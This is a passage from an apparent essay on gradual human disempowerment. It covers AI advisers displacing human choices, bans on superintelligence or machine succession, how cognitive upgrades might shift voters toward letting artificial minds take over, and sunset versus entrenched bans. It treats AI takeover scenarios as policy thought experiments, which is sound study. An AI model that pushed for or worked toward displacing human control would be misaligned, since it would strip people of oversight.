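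They also ask how to distinguish AI that augments human abilities from AI that displaces human influence. Ana's implants make this very hard. If a chip in her head works out an answer and she acts on it, it is unclear whether she or the chip made the decision. We would probably say she did if she could follow the reasoning and reject it. If she has accepted every suggestion for thirty years and could no longer manage without them, her city may be in much the same position as the third one, except that its advisers are inside people's heads.

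*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts of this kind, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and notes that they all assume technical progress in AI will continue without interruption. If progress stalled, delegation might level off while people still made most of the important choices. A baseline limit would then do no harm, because nobody would reach it.

### Who ends the ban

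A ban need not last forever. The Future of Life Institute's signatories give two conditions for lifting the ban they propose, and Scher and colleagues expect theirs to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. A long reflection would also end in a choice. If people become wiser by enhancing themselves, those who make that choice will differ from those who asked for the delay.

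Suppose that public support for letting artificial minds take over rises from one resident in ten in year 0 to nine in ten in year 100. The residents may have learned something important about consciousness or value. Or the upgrades may have made them care less about human beings, or the machines may seem less alien now that the residents resemble them. A vote would not show which explanation is correct, and the residents may not know either.

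One safeguard would be to let people take upgrades that improve memory and concentration during the delay, but not ones that directly alter what they care about. This should help, though new abilities tend to change people's interests anyway. Another safeguard would be to require the agreement of residents who had stopped at thirteen upgrades, so that advocates of succession had to persuade people who still had half of their original links. But these residents might reject a good argument because they could not follow it. They would also die eventually, and replacing them would mean finding young people willing to stop early.

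The city could also decide in year 13, while everyone was still within the limit, but people would then have had little time to reflect and few upgrades to help them. The longer people reflect, and the more they improve themselves to reflect well, the less reason there is to treat their conclusion as the one the founders would have reached.

Tony Rost, who wrote The Regulatory Review's article, complains that none of the state laws on AI personhood has a sunset clause, under which a law lapses unless legislators renew it. He suggests a ten-year limit for Oklahoma's bill, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. This is good advice for a law about a factual question that science may answer, but it is riskier for a ban meant to outlast changes in the people who vote on it. With a ten-year sunset, the ban would need nine renewals to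 last a century. If each had an independent 95 per cent chance of passing, the ban would have a 63 per cent chance of lasting that long, and a lower chance if every upgrade made voters slightly less attached to it.

The founders could instead entrench the ban. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity. Such a clause is a baseline test for laws, because judges compare every later amendment with a fixed starting point rather than with last year's version. The judges would still have to be willing to enforce it, and by year 100 they would have had a hundred upgrades too.
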